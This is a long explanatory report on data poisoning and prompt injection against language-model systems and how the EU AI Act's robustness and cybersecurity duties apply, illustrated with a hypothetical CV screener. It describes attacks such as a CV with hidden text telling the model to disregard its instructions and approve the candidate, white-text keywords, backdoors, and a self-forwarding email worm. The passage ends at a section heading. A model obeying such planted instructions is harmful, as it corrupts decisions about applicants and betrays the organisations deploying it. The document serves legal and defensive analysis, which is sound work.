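# Data poisoning and prompt injection: what robustness duties mean for deployed language-model systems

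## The two attacks and the systems they reach

Data poisoning and prompt injection are attacks on systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and much recent office software. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker crafts input, such as a document with a hidden instruction, to divert a system in use from its intended job without changing the model.

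The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them to withstand such attacks (Article 15). High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, and those in certain regulated products. The duty is difficult to meet because nobody knows how to stop either attack completely. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, observes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that most defences are based on experience rather than proof, so a new attack technique may defeat them. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard meant to spell out the duty, likewise accepts that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk.

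### How a deployed system is put together

A language model computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a passage, adds a token, and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a large amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training compute. No company could write that much text or check it by hand, so developers gather it from the internet, and strangers wrote most of it. Some publishers of training datasets provide only a list of web addresses, and anyone who buys a domain on the list can replace its pages before the developer downloads them.

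Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The developer trains the model on good answers written by people, then trains it to give the kind of answer people prefer. A company that licenses the finished model may fine-tune it again on its own records for one particular task. Outsiders' text gets in at this stage too, though less of it. Developers often recruit large numbers of people to write the examples and rate the answers, and a company's records contain text from letters, emails and forms that other people wrote.

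From this point the weights usually stay fixed, and the model receives any further information as text when it is used. The company that builds the application writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes first, followed by the user's request. Many systems then use a search program to find relevant passages in a store of files and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a company change what the system knows by changing the files, without retraining the model. An attacker who can change the files can also change what the system knows.

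The last part is tools. Ordinary software around the model can treat some of its output as a command, for example to query a database or send an email, then paste the result back into the prompt for the model to continue. A system that works in this loop is an agent. Every tool result is another place where outsiders' text can enter. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classifies only the system prompt and what the user types as trusted, with a reservation about the user's input because someone may trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text. It classifies retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, emails, saved memory and the output of other agents as untrusted.

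Tools also increase the harm an attack can do. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an agent with tools can act on a planted instruction, for example by leaking a record or transferring money, while a plain chatbot would only produce a bad sentence. That contrast holds less well for systems that judge people. If a screening system outputs only a score, but that score decides who gets an interview, a bad output is enough to harm applicants.

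### The attacks defined

**Data poisoning** can happen at either stage of training. The attacker adds or alters training examples, sometimes to change the model's answers on one subject and sometimes to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Ordinary testing has difficulty finding backdoors because a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to type it. According to NIST, an attacker may need to poison only a fairly small share of the training data.

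In **model poisoning**, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or another component, rather than its training data, and offers it to companies that will build on it. Most companies build on somebody else's model, so this is a supply-chain problem like the ones software buyers already know. It is somewhat harder to guard against, though, because scanning a model file for malicious code does not reveal what the weights will do. Researchers whose work NIST summarises have also made backdoors that survived both the buyer's own fine-tuning and additional safety training.

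**Document-store poisoning** means planting material in the files or memory that a deployed system searches, without changing the model itself. NIST classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection, while CEN and CENELEC define data poisoning broadly enough to include data that a system retrieves in use. A separate name is useful because the remedy is different. A company can quickly delete a poisoned document, but it has to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

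**Prompt injection** is input crafted to make a language-model system act against its intended use. Either the user types it in (direct prompt injection) or an attacker hides it in content that the system will read later (indirect prompt injection). In the indirect case, the person using the system is often the victim, and the attacker may never use it at all. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives an example from recruitment. A system for recruiters asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 for security professionals who thought they already knew this problem.

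Hidden text can also contain false facts or keywords instead of a command. A job candidate could add an invented qualification in white letters on a white page, or copy in the skills from the job advertisement the same way. This is data injection, whereas instruction injection uses hidden text to tell the model what to do. CEN and CENELEC define indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions within data, which on a plain reading excludes data injection. NIST defines it by the joining of untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt, which is arguably wide enough to cover both. A provider that works only from the narrower definition may well buy a filter that looks for commands and would miss a copied list of skills.

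Jailbreaking is often listed alongside data poisoning and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round a model's restrictions, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. The user is the attacker, as in direct prompt injection, and NIST classes both as direct prompting attacks. A jailbreaker wants forbidden output, whereas someone injecting a prompt into a business application usually wants ordinary but wrong output, such as an undeserved high score. An outsider can also hide jailbreak wording in a document.

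An adversarial example is a normal input with a small alteration that causes a model to make a serious mistake. The best-known cases involve images, such as altered stop signs that recognition software took for speed-limit signs. The alteration exploits a quirk in what the model learned and need not mean anything to a person, while most injected text is plain language that a person could read and follow. The two can overlap, because attackers can use automated search to find odd strings of characters that make a language model more likely to comply, then put such a string in a document. The distinction still matters for reading the rules, because the draft standard's scope statement names adversarial examples, data poisoning and model poisoning but not prompt injection, although the definitions that follow include it.

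### A common cause and a difference in reach

All these attacks work because a language model learns from and reads text that other people control. Training fits the model's weights to whatever the dataset contains and does not distinguish planted examples from the rest. In use, the model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single sequence of tokens.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. If a website pastes what a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and change what the database does. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command first and passing the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets that text as an instruction. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection and several other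 older software flaws, and note that in each earlier case engineers solved the problem by separating commands from data rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input.

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous if it leads anyone to expect the same fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark a passage as data and train the model to respect the marking, but the underlying technology does not make that distinction. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Narisetty and colleagues reach much the same view because SQL has a formal grammar that lets a program tell a command from a value, and natural language has none. These arguments do not show that every injection will succeed, but they do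 imply that models as currently built cannot guarantee protection on their own.

For a defender, the attacks differ mainly in how far the damage reaches. Poisoning usually changes the model itself, and the change is present in every run, for every customer, until someone replaces the model, even if a backdoor is triggered only occasionally. But the attacker has to act before or during training, perhaps long before anyone has thought of the application. Prompt injection changes only one run, but it works immediately, and an attacker who can see the result can adjust the text and try again.

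Injected text can affect more than one request if it is stored. A document containing injected text affects each request that retrieves it. An agent that follows an injected instruction may also save text to its memory or send it on. NIST describes a malicious email that tells a model in an email program to forward similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, which would make it a kind of worm. Investigators can probably find injected text in the system's own records, if the company keeps them, but to find poisoned text they have to search a training set that may belong to another firm.

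### The CV screener

A hypothetical but ordinary case illustrates these differences. A software company sells a system that screens job applications. It licenses a large language model from another firm and fine-tunes it on recruiters' notes about past candidates. An employer buys the system and uses it to screen 20,000 CVs a year.

The screener follows the usual pattern for such products, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Software first extracts names, jobs and qualifications from CVs with widely varied layouts. The system then scores each applicant against the job description, ranks the applicants, and passes a shortlist to a recruiter, who makes the final decision. Some older products score by counting weighted keywords, so stuffing a CV with the right terms would work on them too, but instruction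 injection works only on a system that can follow instructions. The screener in this example uses the language model to produce the score. It also has a document store containing job descriptions and the employer's scoring guides, a tool that writes scores to the employer's applicant database, and a tool that drafts emails to candidates.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the provider is the software company. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The firm behind the language model supplies a general-purpose AI model, which can be used for many tasks and built into other companies' systems. The Act also calls that firm a provider, but of a model rather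 than a system, so "model supplier" is a less confusing name for it. Punzi and colleagues stress that the company that built the finished high-risk system is responsible for it, even though that company may be unable to find out how the model supplier trained the model.

The possible attackers differ mostly in what they can write to.

| Possible attacker | What they can write to | Attack | How long the effect lasts |
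|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Their own CV and cover letter | Indirect prompt injection | The run that reads the CV, though the score stays on file |
| Recruiter at the employer | Requests typed into the screener | Direct prompt injection | That session |
| Employee or contractor with editing rights | Scoring guides and job descriptions | Document-store poisoning | Until someone removes the document |
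| Author of past hiring notes | Fine-tuning data | Data poisoning | Until the software company retrains the model |
| Owner of a website | The model supplier's pre-training data | Data poisoning | As long as anyone uses that version of the model |
| Someone with access to the model before delivery | The pre-trained model | Model poisoning | Until the software company replaces the model |

The applicant doesn't need to break in, because the screener exists to read what strangers send it, and all of them would gain from a better score. The other attackers need either a position inside one of the three firms or a good deal of patience. Recruiters also quote from CVs in their notes, so if the software company later fine-tunes the model on those notes, text that an applicant planted for a single run may end up in the training data.

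### How EU product-safety law works

The AI Act treats the screener as a product, so it falls under the EU's established routine for product safety. The legislator states in broad terms what the product must achieve, as Article 15 does for security. European standards bodies then write technical standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The JRC, the Commission's research service, describes these standards as concrete ways to meet the legal requirements. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard. Any company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirement. Before the product goes on sale, somebody must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment, and the provider then puts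 the CE marking on it.

The provider often carries out the assessment itself. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace how the Act took this procedure from the common framework behind EU rules on products such as machinery and toys. For some products, an independent body has to carry out the assessment. For AI systems in employment, the Act prescribes an internal check with no outside body, so the software company examines its own screener. This makes a good standard more important, because it gives the company something other than its own opinion to measure against. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies responsible, circulated their text on AI cybersecurity for comment in May 2026, but it is still a draft, marked on the cover as not yet a European Standard, and so confers no presumption of conformity.

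## Which systems are covered, who is responsible and from when

Article 15 applies to a system based on its purpose, regardless of how easy it is to attack. A company therefore has to classify the system first, then identify its provider, and then check when the duty starts to bind that provider. The rules on all three points changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the current wording.

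The Act covers a software company in the United States if it sells its screener in the EU, or if someone in the EU uses the scores.

### Is the system high-risk?

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The system must be a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this route slightly. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act's high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery, which will get equivalent rules under its own law.

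The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Coverage depends on the purpose the provider intends, and under the Act both sales material and the manual are evidence of that purpose, so a company that advertises a tool for ranking people cannot avoid the category by telling customers in the instructions not to use it that way.

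Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of these descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
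- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The screener is high-risk even if, as the software company might argue, it only does preparatory work for the recruiter who makes the final decision, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. Scoring applicants is clearly profiling. The screener also clearly influences the outcome, since a recruiter with 20,000 CVs a year will not read the lowest-ranked ones.

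A product that only copied names, dates and job titles from CVs into a form would more plausibly count as a narrow procedural tool. An applicant could still put an invented qualification in the CV for the tool to copy, and the scoring software would then rely on it. Article 15 would not apply to the copying tool, so the provider of the scoring system would have to deal with the false entry.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version, as the law firm Cooley explains in its summary of the Omnibus. A competitor or a journalist can therefore at least find out that a company has claimed the exemption.

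Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidance on these questions by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out only on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter for compliance staff, reported that final adoption was due by the end of the year and that the draft would shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027. The guidelines are not binding, and their opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance may be needed to settle the status of the copying tool, but not that of the screener.

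### Who is the provider?

As the screener's provider, the software company must ensure that the system meets Article 15 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

The employer starts out as the deployer, but it can become a provider under Article 25, for example by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or by substantially modifying such a system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Updating the scoring guides in the document store is ordinary use that the provider should have planned for. Fine-tuning the model on the employer's own hiring records is much more likely to count as substantial, because poisoned data could then enter through a route the provider never assessed.

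The remaining way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This is probably the one that will surprise employers. Suppose an employer licenses a general office assistant and its recruitment team sets the assistant up to rank CVs. On a natural reading of Article 25, the employer has become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need its own conformity assessment and would have to meet the requirements of Article 15 for a system it did not build.

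The original provider normally has to help a company in that position. After the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The seller of an office assistant can easily add such a clause, and an employer that ignores it takes on all of the provider's duties without any right to the information needed to meet them.

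### What must the employer do?

Article 26 gives the deployer its own duties, and making the system resistant to attack is not one of them. The employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if the system appears to present a risk;
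- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

The first of these duties gives the provider considerable influence over the employer's security. If the instructions limit who may edit the scoring guides, or require the employer to convert CVs to plain text before uploading them, an employer that does not comply is in breach. But an employer can hardly be at fault for omitting a precaution that nobody told it about, so a provider whose defences depend on customers taking precautions needs to put those precautions in writing.

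Employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at work. Public-sector employers, such as state hospitals, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, but most private employers do not have to.

### A customer-service chatbot

Article 15 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not apply to an online shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns, because the chatbot is not a safety component and customer service is not on the Annex III list. The firm that built the chatbot is still a provider under the Act's definitions, but its main duty is to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

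The chatbot is not necessarily safer than the screener. If it can look up orders and issue refunds, an attacker may have more to gain from it than a job applicant has from the screener. The Act classifies systems by the harm they can do to people's health, safety and rights, and fraudulent refunds mostly harm the shop. If the chatbot leaks customers' addresses, the customers have to rely on data protection law.

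A system's classification can change with its use. If the shop's owner lets the same chatbot decide which customers are creditworthy enough for instalments, it becomes a credit-scoring system, which is on the list. If the recruitment team uses it to sort job applicants, the shop is in the same position as the employer with the office assistant.

### When do the duties start?

| Date | What starts to apply |
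|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system; the Commission's power to fine model suppliers |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, for Annex III systems such as the screener |
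| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI systems in Annex I products |

The screener's date was originally 2 August 2026. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says it changed the date because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready in time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline for the standards in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

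Digital-rights groups opposed the wider package that included the delay, calling it a retreat from protections the EU had only just adopted. The EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core rules for high-risk systems. The missing standards only partly justify the delay, because harmonised standards are voluntary and a company could have started on Article 15 without one. The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the rules only once standards or other support were available, with the present dates as a backstop. The final text has fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan around, but the rules will apply even if the cybersecurity standard isn't ready.

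The delay also gives providers another sixteen months to qualify products for an exemption, and this less visible effect may matter more. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A screener that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 until its design changes significantly.

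It is hard to say how long a screener would stay outside the Act. Providers often replace the underlying language model, and because that model produces the scores, replacing it looks like a significant change of design, though no court has ruled on this. If it is one, a provider that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to keep an old model in service, even when a newer one resists injection better.

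Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This date comes from the rule on systems already on the market, although Cooley presents it as a general extension for the public sector. A city that buys a newly launched screener in 2028 therefore should not count on two more years to comply.

### Fines and supervision

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This includes failing to meet Article 15, which is one of the provider's duties. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small software company with a turnover of €20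 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000 for failing to meet Article 15.

National authorities will supervise the screener, because one company made the model and another made the system. If a model supplier sold its own screening product, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that product instead. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists areas, including the courts, the police and financial institutions, that stay with national authorities even when the same company makes the model and the system.

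### What the model supplier owes

The firm that supplies the language model has had its own duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires it to document the model, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The information for those companies should cover where the training data came from and how the supplier selected it. This helps them judge the risk of poisoning but does not guarantee that the data is clean.

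Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Suppliers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Fine-tuning the model for a screener will not normally bring the software company under these rules, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used in the original training.

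Suppliers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. The security commitment is mainly about preventing theft of the model's weights, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. This helps somewhat against model poisoning, because someone who cannot reach the weights cannot tamper with them. Other commitments deal with filtering training data and resisting jailbreaks, but they target a short list of large dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and not smaller harms such as an undeserved job interview. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk within the supplier's own organisation.

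A supplier could keep all these commitments and the screener could still fail Article 15. The supplier secures the model without knowing what others will build with it. It does not choose the screener's prompts, document store or tools, and it has not tested whether a sentence hidden in a CV changes a candidate's rank. Article 16 makes the software company responsible for the screener's compliance with Article 15. The Code also gives no presumption of conformity, even for the supplier's own duties. As the European Parliament points out, only a harmonised standard can give one, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

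Article 25(4) requires the software company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this rule, which should help a small company negotiate with a very large one. The rule also applies to models that anyone can download for free, which is awkward because a company that downloads one may never speak to anybody at the supplier.

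### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to other devices or networks. A high-risk AI system can fall under both this Act and the AI Act. To spare companies from proving the same thing twice, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats such a system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and the manufacturer must have the required processes for handling vulnerabilities. The declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

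The last condition means that securing the login page and patching the servers is not enough to satisfy Article 15, because the declaration must still show that the product is protected to the level Article 15 requires. Under the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment. The rule mainly reduces paperwork. The Omnibus copied it into the AI Act, mostly to make it easier to find, and its preamble specifies that the relationship between the two laws does not change.

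The rule also covers only cybersecurity, so Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply in full. Hannes Snellman, a law firm that publishes an annotated copy of the Cyber Resilience Act, says Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to bind the screener's provider.

Many screeners will not qualify, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and a service that customers reach only through a web browser is generally not one. If the software company sells a program that recruiters install, the Act covers the program and the online processing it depends on. A company that sells only access to a website will most likely have to meet Article 15 directly.

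### Data protection and product liability

Data protection law already applies to the screener and will be the main legal protection for applicants until December 2027. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, including the integrity of the systems that process personal data. It binds both the employer and a software company that handles CVs on the employer's behalf, and it also applies to the shop's chatbot. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A recruiter who simply accepts the screener's shortlist may therefore not count as a human decision-maker.

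The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and manufacturers cannot reduce their liability because an attacker exploited the flaw. This could matter a great deal for medical devices that rely on a poisoned model, but it will rarely help a rejected applicant. The directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss.

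### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the government published in January 2025, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and address the organisations that run AI systems as well as those that develop them. The code is voluntary, so a British employer using the screener would breach no AI-specific security law by ignoring it, although UK data protection law requires appropriate security.

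In the United States, medical devices are the clearest example. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should address when they apply for approval. Such guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignored it would need a good explanation, because the agency decides whether a device may be sold and a separate statute requires makers of internet-connected devices to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities.

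China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, legally require companies that offer such services to the public to use lawful sources of training data and to improve the data's quality, but don't mention poisoning specifically. China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework does mention attackers tampering with training data, but it has no legal force.

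## What level of protection Article 15 requires

The first paragraph of Article 15 requires the screener to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no figure for how secure the screener has to be. Later paragraphs add detail on errors and attacks, and Articles 8 and 9 supply the factors that decide what is appropriate.

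The 2026 Omnibus left the wording of all three articles unchanged, as the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But it requires the Commission to specify where Articles 9 to 15 may apply in reduced form to AI in certain Annex I products, such as medical devices, because other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. That exception does not cover the screener, which is on the Annex III list.

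### Errors and attacks

Paragraph 4, which deals with accidents, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, such as a backup that takes over when something fails. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

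Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures against the attacks the paragraph lists.

In machine learning, robustness means stable performance under changed conditions, whether the change is accidental or deliberate, and researchers call resistance to deliberate manipulation adversarial robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the Act splits this concept by intention, treating accidental causes under robustness in paragraph 4 and most of adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. They support this with the drafting history. The EU's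 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 white paper treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission's 2021 proposal was the first official text to move it to cybersecurity. One passage of the Act's preamble still treats it as part of robustness, so an engineer who reads only the preamble could easily look for the duty in the wrong paragraph.

The same sentence in a CV can fall under either paragraph 4 or paragraph 5. If a security trainer quotes a typical injected instruction as an example from a course and the screener obeys it, paragraph 4 applies because nobody has attacked the system. If another applicant hides the same sentence in white text, paragraph 5 applies.

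Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as stricter about errors than about attacks, because paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, while the duty on attacks requires only that it be "resilient". They suggest that providers can mostly control errors but cannot control attackers. The drafting history makes this reading less certain. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the original proposal, which required only that systems be resilient as regards errors. Legislators added "as possible" later, and they seem at least as likely to have been acknowledging that perfect resilience is unattainable as setting a higher standard. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 applies to both duties.

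A clearer difference is that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, not organisational measures. Critics objected to this during drafting, and Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether cybersecurity includes organisational measures anyway. A provider would be unwise to rely on the omission. Deciding who may edit the scoring guides, or who checks recruiters' notes before the company trains on them, is an organisational measure, and the company probably could not resist poisoning without it.

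### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control

The measures against AI-specific attacks must serve to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The Act does not define these verbs. On an ordinary reading, they might mean the following for the screener:

| Verb | Hidden instruction in a CV | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The software passes only visible text to the model | The company checks the source of recruiters' notes before training |
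| Detect | The software flags a CV that contains invisible text | Testers notice odd scores whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Respond | The system withholds the score and alerts a recruiter | The company suspends the model |
| Resolve | The recruiter has the CV scored again, and the company closes the gap | The company removes the notes and retrains |
| Control for | Recruiters also review a sample of low-ranked applicants | The company regularly compares scores with those of another model |

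"Control for" is the least clear. It most likely means limiting or allowing for the effect of attacks that the other measures miss.

Only the first of the five verbs is about stopping an attack before it starts, so legislators probably did not expect prevention always to work. The plain-language summary that the European Commission prints above the article mentions only measures to prevent attacks. It is not binding, and a provider that relied on it would overlook most of the list. The words "where appropriate" allow a provider to leave out a measure that makes no sense for its system, but the provider should expect an authority to ask why.

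### Which attacks are covered?

Paragraph 5 describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, and model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". The screener's licensed model is such a component, because the software company fine-tuned it. But the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues analyse uses other companies' models without further training, so a tampered model in that system would not literally be a component used in training. Document-store poisoning does not touch the training data either. These gaps don't free the provider from dealing with such attacks, because the list of what the solutions "shall include" is not exhaustive, as Nolte and colleagues point out.

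The paragraph does not name prompt injection. Its closest phrase is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. An instruction hidden in a CV fits that description because it is an input designed to produce a wrong score. The CV also fits the usual idea of an adversarial example, since someone has altered an ordinary document to mislead the model.

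Instruction injection fits the phrase reasonably well, although the two glossed terms come mostly from research on models that sort inputs into categories. A language model that follows an injected instruction is doing what it was trained to do, but whether its output is a mistake depends on the task. The screener's task is to score candidates against a job description, so a top score for an unqualified candidate is a mistake even if the model was following an instruction.

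Data injection fits less well. If a CV contains an invented degree, the model may reason correctly from false information, as a recruiter would from a forged certificate, and nobody would call an ordinary lie in a CV a cyberattack. Hidden keywords, however, exploit a difference between the text the software extracts and the text the recruiter sees. That difference is a vulnerability of the system, even if the model makes no mistake.

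The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. In software, a flaw is usually a programmer's error. Prompt injection would not count under that meaning, since it works on models that run exactly as built. Nolte and colleagues argue for a wider meaning, under which a model flaw is any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. A model's inability to keep instructions apart from data would then qualify. They call for standards to settle the meaning, so a provider should not rest its whole analysis on this term.

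One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is AI-specific is to imagine replacing the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people, and see whether the vulnerability disappears. Suppose a CV contains two hidden lines, one an instruction to the model and the other a set of keywords. If a program that only counts keywords replaced the model, the instruction would stop working but the keywords would still work. On this test, the instruction falls under paragraph 5's list of AI-specific attacks and the measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. Only the general duty to resist manipulation applies to the keywords.

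That general duty is the firmest basis for covering both data poisoning and prompt injection, since each is an attempt to alter the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. Article 9 also covers both, because it requires the provider to deal with all known and reasonably foreseeable risks, whether or not Article 15 lists them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracts 40 sources of risk from Articles 9 to 15, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial input, and stresses that these are a minimum. Prompt injection is among the best-known risks of language models, so no provider could plausibly call it unforeseeable. *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026), by the law firm Heuking, also discusses prompt injection under Articles 9, 14 (human oversight) and 15, without tying it to a particular phrase.

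Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, whereas an attacker can lead an agent through a series of individually harmless steps that are harmful in combination. This criticism is fair, and a provider that used the list as a checklist for an agent would miss such attacks. The criticism applies less to the general duty, which they also consider broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation.

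### Who is an unauthorised third party?

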